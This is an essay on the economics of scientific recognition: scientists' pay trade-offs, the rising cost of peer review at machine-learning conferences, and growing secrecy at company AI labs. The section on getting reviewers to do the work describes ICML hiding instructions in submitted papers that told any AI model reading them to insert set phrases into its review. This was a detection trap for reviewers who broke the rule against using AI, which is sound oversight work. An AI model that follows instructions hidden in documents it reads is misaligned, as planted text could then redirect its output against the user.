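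Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering how much extra pay they would want for giving up publishing. Some would refuse almost any amount. But among those most likely to look for research jobs in industry, over a third would give up publishing for no extra pay.

The wage gap in the market therefore depends on how many secretive jobs there are to fill. Suppose that four of ten scientists would give up publishing for no extra pay, and the other six would want an extra $5,000, $10,000, $15,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $50,000. The average across all ten is $13,000. If secretive companies need only four scientists, they can hire the first four at no extra pay. If they need seven and have to offer everyone the same salary, they must pay each an extra $15,000. So a small wage gap does not prove that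 most scientists care little about publishing.

A company that hires only people who would give up publishing without extra pay may get weaker scientists. Sauermann and Roach found that people who rated their own ability highly, or had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. This may partly explain why Stern found such a large discount, since the biologists he studied came from leading institutions.

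The best scientists still cost employers more, even when they are allowed to publish. *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2011), an earlier working paper about 1,400 life scientists, found that abler scientists expected higher pay whether or not they could publish. In the example at the start, the abler biologist costs $90,000 if allowed to publish, and the other costs $72,000 if not. Recognition saves the employer money relative to what the same person would want without it, and Dasgupta's claim depends on that comparison.

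These answers come from surveys, and people may choose differently when they have a real offer. Stern's data are better in this respect because his biologists had real offers, but the surveys have the advantage of including people who would never have applied for a secretive job.

Roach and Sauermann also followed 854 doctoral students at 39 US universities, and their results give some evidence about Dasgupta's suggestion that training creates a taste for the scientific life. According to Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers*, 80% began their doctorates interested in an academic career, but a third of these had lost interest by the time they had nearly finished. Worries about getting a job or a grant did not seem to explain the change. People can lose interest in universities and still want recognition, but the result makes it harder to believe that a government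 could produce more academics willing to accept modest pay simply by training more students.

### AI researchers

Nobody seems to have repeated Stern's comparison for AI researchers. The closest recent study, by Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The top 1% of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001.

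This comparison does not measure how much extra pay scientists get for giving up publishing, because the highly paid scientists in it still publish. It also compares different people, who may differ in ability even if their publication records are similar. However, Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. Many are evidently willing to publish less in a job with other attractions, probably including pay.

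Companies may also offer interesting work. In an older survey by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, between 64% and 70% of people with AI doctorates said opportunities for growth, professional culture, technical challenge and ownership of their research were each extremely important in choosing a job. Respondents rated universities and private companies above government on all four. If a company offers challenging problems and some control over them, a university has to rely more on recognition to make up for lower pay.

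### Curiosity, recognition and later pay

Stephan and Levin (1996), in *Property Rights and Entrepreneurship in Science*, write that scientists do research because they love solving puzzles, want a reputation, and know that success brings money. Economists sometimes call these motives the puzzle, the ribbon and the gold.

Scientists' pay seems low for the amount of training they need, which is some evidence that they work for the enjoyment of solving puzzles. But Dasgupta would explain the low pay by recognition, so it doesn't show which motive matters more. Stephan and Levin's evidence about behaviour is more useful. During the race to develop superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance), scientists at the company Bellcore had someone drive their paper to a journal because overnight delivery was too slow. Curiosity might have kept them in the laboratory until the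 experiment worked, but it doesn't explain their hurry to submit the paper.

Sauermann and Roach's surveys come closer to separating curiosity from recognition. For *The Price of Silence*, they asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in whether scientists could publish. Someone who only wanted to solve interesting problems should have asked for about the same salary in each. Some respondents did, and a few seemed to regard publishing as a burden, but many wanted more money if they could not publish.

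In the 2014 survey, this extra amount was higher for people who cared more about recognition from their peers, as Dasgupta would expect. It was also higher for those who wanted to contribute to society. A scientist who wants a discovery to help other people has a reason to publish it even without getting any credit. Recognition therefore explains some of the extra amount, but probably not all of it.

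A scientist's reason for publishing may affect how they respond when a company offers a patent instead of a publication. Sauermann and Roach point out that patents increasingly bring recognition from other scientists. Someone who publishes mainly for recognition might therefore be happy with a patent, and earn more money too, so the desire for recognition could lead to less openness. A patent would not satisfy someone who wants everyone to be able to use the discovery.

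The third explanation is that publishing is an investment. Papers show other employers what a scientist can do, and those employers may never hear about excellent work done at a secretive company. Suppose a biologist gives up $18,000 a year for four years to publish, and the papers lead to a job that pays an extra $10,000 a year for twenty years. The biologist gives up $72,000 and later gains $200,000, so even someone who cared only about money might accept the lower salary at first.

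Williams notes that Stern's results are consistent with the investment explanation. The biologists Stern studied were near the start of their careers, when a good publication record has the most time to benefit them. If investment were the whole explanation, scientists close to retirement should be unwilling to take less pay to publish. Comparing their job offers with those of younger scientists would be a good test.

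*The Price of Silence* provides a less direct test. Among people who considered publishing equally important, those with different reasons for publishing wanted different amounts of extra pay to give it up. Sauermann and Roach suggest that this may be because money can replace some benefits of publishing more easily than others. For example, a higher salary now can make up for a lower one later, but it cannot replace a contribution to science. This result and the finding about peer recognition suggest that investment is only part of the explanation. However, scientists may not know their own motives well, and some may say they want to advance knowledge because it sounds better than wanting a raise.

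Sauermann and Roach warn that scientists who accept lower pay as an investment may later want higher wages or leave for another employer, so the first employer's saving may not last.

### Who bears the cost

When university scientists accept lower pay, the savings mostly benefit the taxpayers and foundations that fund research, who can pay for more of it with the same money. At companies that allow publishing, the savings go to the owners.

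The economists Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein used Stern's result in a 2008 model of where research should take place. Williams describes their example of a drug that needs ten successful stages of research and will be worth $10 billion if all ten succeed. Suppose each stage has an even chance of success (this figure and the costs below are invented). Ignoring research costs, the project is worth less than $10 million on average before the first stage and $5 billion before the last.

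If universities can do a stage for $4 million and a company would have to pay $5 million, the saving matters a great deal at the first stage and hardly at all at the last. By the last stage, it is more important that scientists keep working on the drug rather than switch to a more interesting problem, so a company should take over. In this model, universities are cheaper because scientists value control over their own research, so they would be cheaper even if nobody cared about recognition.

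The scientists bear the cost in lost income. A biologist who turns down $108,000 for a job that pays $90,000, and would make the same choice again, has given up $18,000 for something worth at least that much to them, so the arrangement has not obviously harmed anyone. The arrangement is harder to defend if the biologist accepted low pay hoping for a career they never got.

That happens often in the life sciences. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports a base wage of $61,008 for postdoctoral researchers and says that about 26% of academic postdocs in the life sciences get faculty jobs. Suppose each postdoc gives up $40,000 a year for four years, or $160,000 in all. For every one who gets a faculty job, almost three others give up the same amount, so the group gives up about $615,000 per faculty job. Not all postdocs want a faculty job, and some enjoy the work enough to think it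 worth the lost pay.

They also cannot count on earning the money back later. Shulamit Kahn and Donna Ginther studied whether postdoctoral training in biomedicine leads to higher pay. *Warning* (Terry, 2017), an article about their work, concludes that future earnings may not be a good reason to take a postdoctoral job.

A scientist with debts or children to support may value recognition as much as anyone and still be unable to afford to give up the extra $18,000. If the pay gap grows, a larger share of the scientists who stay in universities will be people with other money to live on.

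## Machine-learning conferences and the cost of judging papers

Recognition can reward good research only if peers can tell it from bad. Dasgupta relies on peer review to make that distinction, so his claim that recognition is cheap depends on reviewing taking few resources. Machine learning, the branch of computer science behind modern AI, is a hard test of that claim because submissions have grown much faster than the supply of experienced reviewers.

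Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers much as journals do. The leading ones in machine learning are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

### Priority before judgement

Machine-learning researchers usually claim priority with a preprint, a paper they put online before anyone has reviewed it. Most use arXiv, a free archive that dates each paper and normally posts it within a few days. Its moderators check that each paper is plausible research on a suitable subject, but not that its claims are true.

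In December 2013, for example, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted a preprint on the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate data such as images. Three researchers at DeepMind posted a very similar method less than four weeks later. Conferences accepted both papers in 2014, after the preprints had shown who came first. Researchers usually credit both teams, though the first paper has far more citations.

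A preprint makes a method public at once, but few people may notice it among thousands of others. Conference acceptance helps readers choose which papers to read. ICLR's organisers, explaining their 2027 rules, say the main purpose of reviewing is to help researchers "separate signal from noise". They add that institutions use acceptance as a guide when awarding jobs, tenure and grants.

Researchers also gain standing from citations and good scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing methods. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up, and much of the field soon adopted its approach. Judging a method by its benchmark score takes little effort because a computer does the scoring. However, a high score does not show why a method works, and a model may do well only because its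 training data included the test answers.

### How many hours reviewing takes

ICML received 4,990 submissions in 2020, according to Stelmakh's *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer-review process* (2020). In 2026 it received almost five times as many.

| | Submissions, 2025 | Submissions, 2026 | Latest acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 11,603 | 19,525 | 27% (2026) |
| ICML | 12,107 | 24,661 | 27% (2026) |
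| NeurIPS | 21,575 | 30,709 | 25% (2025) |

These figures come from the fact sheets of ICLR (2026) and ICML (2026), Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for reforming peer review. Total submissions rose by 65% in a year, to about 75,000. The number of different papers is smaller, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference.

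ICLR's acceptance rate counts withdrawn papers in the total submitted. The conference accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision in 2026, according to its retrospective (ICLR, 2026).

The number of reviewers has not kept up with submissions. ICLR's submissions grew by 68% between 2025 and 2026, but its reviewers by only 18%, to 21,674. ICML had 17,886 reviewers in 2026, and NeurIPS had 20,518 in 2025.

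*Change the Funnel* assumes that a review takes two hours, while *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) assumes three. A 2021 survey of reviewers for ISMIR, a conference on music and computing, also found an average of three hours. The table uses both figures and assumes three reviews per NeurIPS submission.

| 2026 conference | Reviews | Hours, at two per review | Hours, at three per review |
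|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 76,139 | 152,000 | 228,000 |
| ICML (main track) | 90,822 | 182,000 | 272,000 |
| NeurIPS | 92,127 | 184,000 | 276,000 |
| Total | 259,088 | 518,000 | 777,000 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the total is between 259 and 389 years of work. It leaves out most of the discussion after the first reviews and the time of the area chairs, who oversee reviewers and recommend decisions. This omitted work can add many hours. In a survey by ICML (2012), 161 people reported spending an average of 28 hours each on the whole process.

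If a reviewer's time is worth $50 an hour (an invented figure), the conferences receive $26 million to $39 million of unpaid work a year, roughly half of what the 99 leading science prizes pay out.

Judging a paper still takes much less time than the research itself. Each submission gets about three reviews, which together take up to ten hours. Three months of one person's research is about 500 hours of work, so judging the paper adds about 2%.

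### When writing takes less time than reviewing

AI can make a weak paper worth submitting by reducing the time it takes to write. Suppose an author values an acceptance as much as 100 hours of work, and a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance. Submitting it is then worth ten hours of work on average, so nobody would spend 200 hours writing it. But an author who can produce it with AI in five hours comes out ahead, while the reviewers spend ten hours judging it. The effort of writing used to deter most such submissions without any work by the conferences.

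ICLR's organisers say that AI can now generate "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot understand or check the claims in them. But they say much of the growth in submissions came before AI tools were good enough to play a large part in research.

AI writing has nevertheless spread quickly. NeurIPS (2026) ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on papers submitted to two of its smaller tracks, one for position papers (which argue for a view) and one for datasets and evaluation methods. The table shows how many papers had at least half their passages flagged as AI-generated.

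| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position papers | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| Datasets and evaluations | 5.6% | 43.7% |

The detector flagged none of the 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms probably explain little of the increase. But it can overstate how much of a paper AI wrote, because it classifies passages of about 300 words at a time. With passages of about 100 words, the 2026 figure for position papers fell to 62.3%. AI-written text does not prove that the research is poor, since someone who writes English badly may use AI to describe good work.

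The position-paper track allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. Its chairs rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, and asked for proof that people had done most of the writing in another 123, such as earlier versions of the file. They argued that authors who submit AI-generated text leave reviewers with the work of checking it.

Enforcing such rules also takes time. ICLR's organisers found many submissions in 2026 that cited nonexistent papers. Their software for finding these references often flagged real ones, so at least three people checked each suspect paper before the organisers rejected it.

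### How consistent the decisions are

In 2014, NeurIPS's organisers gave 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Each accepted a little under a quarter of the papers and rejected about 57% of those the other accepted. In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23%, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If the committees had chosen at random, each would have rejected more than three quarters of the papers the other accepted, so their decisions were informative but also depended a great deal on luck.

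Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, later found that among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014, the reviewers' scores did not predict how often other researchers cited them.

Luck in reviewing gives researchers less reason to work hard. In the earlier example, hard work raised the chance of a discovery from 10% to 40%, and recognition had to be worth about 67 to motivate it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers accept 60% of papers with a real discovery and 20% of papers without one. Hard work then raises the chance of acceptance only from 24% to 36%, so acceptance has to be worth about 167. Citations can correct some of the reviewers' mistakes, but often too late for someone looking for a job.

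Because acceptance depends partly on luck, authors also have a reason to resubmit rejected papers. An author who tries up to three conferences, with a one-in-four chance at each, has a 58% chance of getting the paper accepted. On average the author submits it 2.3 times, which takes reviewers about 24 hours in all. ICML's organisers worry that noisy scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers. In 2026 they asked authors with several submissions to rank their own papers, so that area chairs could look again at reviews that didn't match the ranking.

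The later evidence on consistency is less direct. In 2025 the chairs of NeurIPS wrote that the conference's growth was making decisions noisier, because they had to recruit less experienced people and new topics had few experts. Some reviewers raised their scores only to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in private. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that experimenters had put into a paper.

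More reviews per paper would reduce the role of luck but take more of reviewers' time. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* counts 125,048 first-round reviews of 40,458 papers for ICLR 2027, or about 375,000 hours of work at three hours per review. It estimates that extra reviews would take another 98,000 hours.

*Change the Funnel* proposes that authors first compare short summaries of one another's papers, spending six minutes on each summary. Only the best 30% of submissions would then receive full reviews. This method would take 3.4 hours per submission instead of six, and would have saved NeurIPS about 80,000 hours in 2026. However, a good paper with a dull summary might never get a careful reading.

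### Getting reviewers to do the work

Reviewing has the same moral hazard that Dasgupta sees in research. An area chair can see that a review has arrived, but not whether the reviewer spent three hours on it or ten minutes. Recognition is a weak remedy because authors do not know who reviewed their papers, so a careful reviewer gains little reputation in the field. ICML gives awards to reviewers, but in 2026 a quarter of reviewers received gold and another quarter silver, which may be too many for either award to carry much prestige.

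AI can produce a plausible review in seconds, which makes the problem worse. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes an analysis that classified 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated.

Conferences therefore increasingly require authors to review papers, and punish those who do it badly by rejecting their own submissions. NeurIPS rejected 11 papers in 2025 because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer.

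ICML went further in 2026. Some of its reviewers had agreed not to use AI, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their writing. The organisers hid instructions in each paper that only an AI model would read, telling it to include in its review two phrases chosen at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the hidden instructions caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. ICML rejected 497 papers as a result.

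The trap caught only careless offenders. In a later anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, often because they felt overwhelmed by the number of papers. In a sample of reviews of papers under the ban, a detector classed only about half as written by people.

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment on 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to let reviewers use some AI. They randomly assigned a tenth of these papers to reviewers who were barred from using it. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers in that group and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were almost the same. So many reviewers broke the rules that we can learn little from this about reviews written entirely by AI, but the results suggest that allowing limited help does little harm. Of the reviewers who used AI, 76% said it saved them time.

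### Limits on submissions

Organisers have also begun to limit submissions. Under ICLR's 2027 rules, nobody may be an author on more than 20 papers, and each author may have only one paper with no author qualified to review. If authors exceed these limits, the organisers reject the excess papers at random.

The limit of 20 will affect few people, since under 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The other limit matters more, because about a fifth of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author qualified to review. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors included a reviewer. But some of these submissions were excellent, and a newcomer with two good papers now has to hold one back or find an experienced co-author. ICLR's organisers admit that this may tempt established researchers to put their names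 on work they did not do, which would give them recognition they had not earned.

In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, ICML's chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, object to "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme.

arXiv has tightened its rules too. In October 2025 its computer-science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, because AI had made them so easy to produce. For these papers, judgement now has to come before the preprint.

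### Who pays for the recognition

The conferences still help make a great deal of research public. ICML 2026 alone had 76,159 authors, including company researchers whose employers let them submit. ICLR publishes even the papers it rejects. Many authors also share their code. After NeurIPS began encouraging this in 2019, the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to about three quarters, according to Joelle Pineau and her fellow organisers. In 2026 NeurIPS also turned a long-running challenge to reproduce published results into an official track, which gives researchers some recognition for checking other people's work.

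Reviewing doesn't account for all of this openness, since most preprints would presumably appear anyway. But researchers post them partly in the hope of later recognition, and the conferences help decide who gets it. That seems worth a few hours of unpaid work per paper.

Banerjee and colleagues recommend rewarding each step in proportion to its difficulty, but employers who simply count papers give a small step as much recognition as a large one. A researcher who could publish a result as one paper then gets more recognition by splitting it into four, and reviewers spend 40 hours on it instead of ten.

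Readers also spend time judging papers. The three conferences accepted about 17,200 papers in total in their latest years with published figures. Spending two minutes on each abstract would take a reader 573 hours, or about fourteen working weeks.

Dasgupta's claim about disclosure therefore fits machine-learning conferences better than his claim about cost. Universities and companies still pay little for the reviews they use, largely because the reviewers are unpaid, and these reviewers are increasingly reluctant to do the work properly.

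Checking papers might become easier again with AI. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas et al., 2026) describes a trial at AAAI, another large conference, where an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day. Authors and reviewers preferred its reviews to human ones on some points, including technical accuracy. But ICLR's organisers distinguish a paper's correctness from its importance, which they regard as a matter of the community's taste. An AI system that finds errors could save reviewers many hours, but they would still have to decide which correct papers deserve their esteem.

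## Publishing by company AI laboratories, from the 2010s to 2026

Companies write many of the papers that machine-learning conferences review. In the 2010s the largest technology companies let their AI researchers publish most of what they found, so the researchers could have both a company salary and recognition. Around 2023 the leading companies began keeping much more of their work private.

AI is a good test of Dasgupta's warning about rising private rewards. Researchers began leaving universities for companies long before the companies began withholding more of their results from publication, which makes it easier to separate the causes of the two changes.

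### Hiring academics with a promise to publish

Until the early 2000s, companies and universities did roughly equal amounts of AI research, according to Eastwood, writing for MIT's Sloan School of Management. Companies then gained a large advantage in computing power and data, but many of the people they wanted to hire were professors. In 2013 Google bought a start-up that Geoffrey Hinton had created from his laboratory at the University of Toronto, and he joined Google with two of his students.

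Companies offered these academics money, and Albergotti (2024) writes in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* that they also promised the recruits could keep publishing. Many laboratories let established professors keep their university posts part-time so they could still teach and supervise students, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025).

Apple was slower than most companies to let its AI researchers publish. It published almost no AI research before 2016, and outsiders thought this was hurting its recruitment. That year it hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to direct its AI research, and in December he told researchers at the NeurIPS conference that Apple would let its staff publish. Its first paper, on making artificial images realistic enough to train image-recognition systems, won a best-paper award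 at a leading conference the next year. Apple could easily have offered higher pay instead, so the change suggests that publishing was a cheaper way to attract the people it wanted, or that some of them would not come without it.

OpenAI's founders discussed the same calculation in private. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI released the email in 2024, during a dispute with Musk.

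The best-known result of the open period is the transformer, a neural-network design that lets a model relate each word in a passage to all the others. Eight Google researchers published it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) describes how OpenAI used the design to build the language models behind ChatGPT. Google patented the design, but rivals still built on it.

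Google lost many of the authors as well. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Noam Shazeer left in 2021 to co-found a chatbot company and came back in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. In June 2026 he moved to OpenAI, according to the technology news site The Information. Even if Google had never published the paper, its authors would have taken some of what they knew with them.

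### From ChatGPT to the DeepMind embargo

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, told Hemmadi that until then every major laboratory had published all the time. ChatGPT showed that a company could make a lot of money by selling access to a model instead of describing it in a paper.

The change was obvious by March 2023, when OpenAI released a technical report on its model GPT-4. In 2020, its paper on GPT-3 had given the model's size (175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training) and described its training data. The GPT-4 report had many pages of test results but left out the model's size, design, hardware, data and training method. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

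By Dasgupta's standard, OpenAI's GPT-4 report was an announcement rather than disclosure, since nobody outside the company could have used it to rebuild the model. Yet OpenAI lost little recognition, because anyone could try GPT-4 and see how good it was. A company with a working product can get recognition without explaining its methods, much as Galileo could establish his priority with an anagram. Its researchers may get less recognition, because the report named hundreds of contributors but readers could not tell what any of them had discovered.

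By early 2024 other companies had become more secretive. Albergotti reported that leading AI firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. When he asked the head of one major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Google had revealed little about how its Gemini models worked. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta still published its research and let people download its models.

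Google DeepMind had long prided itself on its papers, so its retreat from publishing was more surprising. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) excerpts an April 2025 Ars Technica report based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists. They said the laboratory had made it harder to publish. "Strategic" papers about generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One current researcher said they could not imagine Google publishing the transformer paper now.

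A six-month embargo only delays a paper, but the delay can deprive a researcher of the recognition for being first. In the protein races, teams eight months behind a rival lost about half their citations. AI researchers may lose more or less than that, but a company that imposes an embargo puts its employees' priority at risk to protect its own lead.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (December 2025) described a study that found AI companies withholding key information. In July 2026 journalists reported that many of the leading AI start-ups publish little. OpenAI still had the most citations among start-ups worth at least $1 billion, but many of those citations are to papers written before it became secretive. Some of the other start-ups build products on another company's models and may have no research to publish.

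Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what independent evaluators of their models could publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets.

### What the counts show

Interviews can exaggerate a trend, since people unhappy about a new policy have more reason to talk to a journalist. Counts of papers show a less dramatic trend. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers experimental papers at five AI conferences, *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) covers preprints, and *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranks institutions by how many papers on language models they produced.

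| Measure | Years | Trend for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conference papers with a company author | 2014–2024 | Up overall, but down since a peak between 2018 and 2021 |
| Number of AI preprints by company authors alone | 2021–2025 | Up |
| Rank by number of language-model papers | 2019–2024 | Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon led at first, but universities such as Tsinghua led by 2024 |

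These trends are compatible. If, hypothetically, companies went from 300 papers to 400 while universities went from 700 to 1,600, the companies' share would fall from 30% to 20% even though they published more. The companies' actual share began to fall before ChatGPT, so the growth of university research probably explains part of the decline.

These counts do not measure how important the papers are, so a company could publish twice as many papers and still withhold the result its rivals most wanted. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti that big technology companies were still publishing many papers, but that these were less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked.

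The conference data give some support to this view. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* found that as the companies' share fell, their papers documented methods and data more thoroughly. It suggests that the remaining papers may be essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds. Companies would find it easiest to be open about research that no product depends on.

In 2024 the best company models that handled both images and text were far ahead of the models that anyone could download and run. The gap was smaller for models that handled only text. Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm, thought this was because companies had developed text models while they were still sharing their methods. If she was right, the new secrecy made it harder for others to catch up. The gap could also have been larger because models that handle images are harder or more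 expensive to build.

### A bargain between scientist and employer

Scott Stern, who had compared biologists' job offers to estimate the monetary value of scientific freedom, later studied with two colleagues when a company should let its scientists publish. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) treats the decision as a bargain. Before the research begins, a scientist and a company agree on a wage, whether to patent the result, and how much of it to publish. The scientist wants money and recognition, but the company wants profit, and publishing makes a competitor more likely to imitate the result.

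If the scientist and the company have equal bargaining power, they choose whatever makes their combined benefit largest and split it equally. Without a patent, they publish if recognition is worth more to the scientist than the company expects to lose from imitation.

Gans and colleagues leave out any benefit to the company itself, such as a better reputation among future recruits. They justify this partly with Stern's finding that companies pay less where scientists can publish, which suggests that the benefit goes mainly to the scientists. The histories of Apple and OpenAI suggest that AI companies did expect to gain recruits, so it makes sense to add that gain. A company then publishes if

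pay the scientist would give up + company's gain in reputation and hiring > expected loss from imitation

Suppose a scientist would give up $80,000 for the chance to publish a result, and the company would gain $30,000 in reputation and easier hiring. Publishing raises the chance that a rival will copy the result by ten percentage points. At first a copy would cost the company $500,000 in profit. A few years later the company has a successful product, and a copy would cost it $5 million. (All the figures are invented.)

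| | Before the product | After the product |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the scientist would give up | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Company's gain in reputation and hiring | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total gain from publishing | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Expected loss from imitation | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Decision | Publish | Keep secret |

The scientist wants recognition as much as before, but the company now has ten times as much to lose. To publish the paper, the scientist would have to be willing to give up more than $470,000.

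The scientist's pay changes too. Suppose that the result, if kept secret, would bring in $1 million before the product and $10 million afterwards, ignoring other costs. Before the product, the combined benefit of publishing is $1,060,000 ($1 million, minus $50,000, plus $110,000). The scientist's half is $530,000, of which $80,000 is recognition and $450,000 is pay. After the product, the two keep the result secret and split $10 million, so the scientist earns $5 million. Someone who saw only that pay had risen and publishing had stopped might think that scientists had become greedier, although their preferences had not changed.

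In the model, the scientist and the company can agree to publish any amount of detail. A report like GPT-4's, which gives results but no methods, is near the bottom of that range.

### Why drug companies still publish

Gans and colleagues point out that drug companies publish a lot despite their large profits, so large profits alone are not enough to end publishing. Between 1985 and 1997, scientists at the drug company Merck published more than 10,000 papers, while those at the chip maker Intel published 665. The two companies differ in many ways, but patents are one likely reason for the gap, because a rival who reads how a patented drug works still cannot sell it.

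In the model, a good patent encourages publishing because it reduces the loss from imitation. But it can also discourage publishing if the company hopes to collect licence fees from whoever builds on the patent later, because a detailed paper helps those people find a way round it.

Patents protect AI research less well than they protect drugs. A drug company can buy a rival's pill and analyse it, but an AI company will find it hard to tell from a rival chatbot's answers how it was trained. Many improvements are also general ideas that a competitor can alter slightly to avoid a patent. An industry grew up around the transformer despite Google's patent on it. Socher told Hemmadi that patents were "kind of silly", although You.com had applied for one on using language models in search, partly to discourage lawsuits.

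Dasgupta's warning therefore needs a condition, because higher private rewards are most likely to end disclosure when publishing would put those rewards at risk. A company with an effective patent can publish its results and keep the profit.

In the model, secrecy could also spread from one company to another. Part of a scientist's recognition comes from later papers that cite the work. If half of the $80,000 value of recognition depends on these citations, it falls to $40,000 when the other laboratories stop publishing. A company that expects to lose $100,000 by publishing would have published when the others did, because the total benefit was $110,000. Once they stop, the benefit falls to $70,000 and the company keeps the result secret. Gans and colleagues show that both an open field and a secretive one can be stable for this reason. In AI the effect is probably weaker than in this example,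 because thousands of university researchers would still cite the paper.

### Pay and the move out of universities

Among the AI researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues tracked, 48% worked in industry in 2001 and 68% in 2019. Between 2001 and 2021, inflation-adjusted pay rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million for the top 1% in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 for the top 1% in universities.

The share of university AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% in about 2010 to 3.4% by the early 2020s. At the earlier rate, a group of academics would lose about 20% of its members in ten years, and at the later rate about 29%. After 2017, the increase among younger researchers came entirely from moves to large, long-established companies. Akcigit and colleagues link this to the transformer, which worked best for companies with a lot of data and computing power.

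They also compared academics who joined companies with academics who moved between universities, so that everyone compared had changed jobs. Three years after moving, those who had joined companies were writing about 65% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had followed the same trend as the others'. They produced several times as many patents, and their pay was 63% higher.

These moves happened between 2004 and 2018, when the best-known AI laboratories still encouraged publishing. So a large part of the loss to open science came before companies tightened their rules on publishing. Most of the researchers probably joined ordinary businesses, where they had products to build and less time to write papers. By 2019 industry employed about two thirds of AI researchers but produced less than a third of the papers.

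Pay offers since then have been far higher. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), an essay on the blog Schneier on Security. That is $62.5 million a year, more than twenty times what the top 1% earned in 2021, even allowing for inflation. Few people receive such offers, but *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes other packages worth over $100 million. It also describes companies that pay departing scientists not to work for up to a year, to keep them from joining a rival. A company has little reason to do this unless the scientist knows something valuable that the company has not published.

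Recognition helps decide which researchers get industry job offers. Schneier and Sanders cite a 2025 analysis of nearly seven million papers, which estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. For these young researchers, recognition led to money, and publishing openly at a university was a way to attract a company's attention.

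Professors disagree about whether it has become harder to combine a company job with a part-time university post. Some told Fortune that nothing had changed, while Anasse Bari of New York University said joint appointments had declined because of competition for talent.

### Competition, safety or easier hiring

At least three things could have made companies publish less. Competition could have made them lose more when rivals copied their work. They could have become more worried about helping people misuse AI. Or they could have found that researchers would now join without being offered the chance to publish.

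The timing fits competition well, since many companies changed their policies soon after ChatGPT. But fears about safety grew at the same time, so the kinds of results that companies withhold are more informative. Anthropic planned to publish its safety research and hold back findings about capabilities. ServiceNow, a business-software company, told Hemmadi that it was less likely to publish on technology it was then building into products. DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could use. If companies had lost interest in publishing, they would have cut back on all kinds of papers, not mainly the commercially valuable ones.

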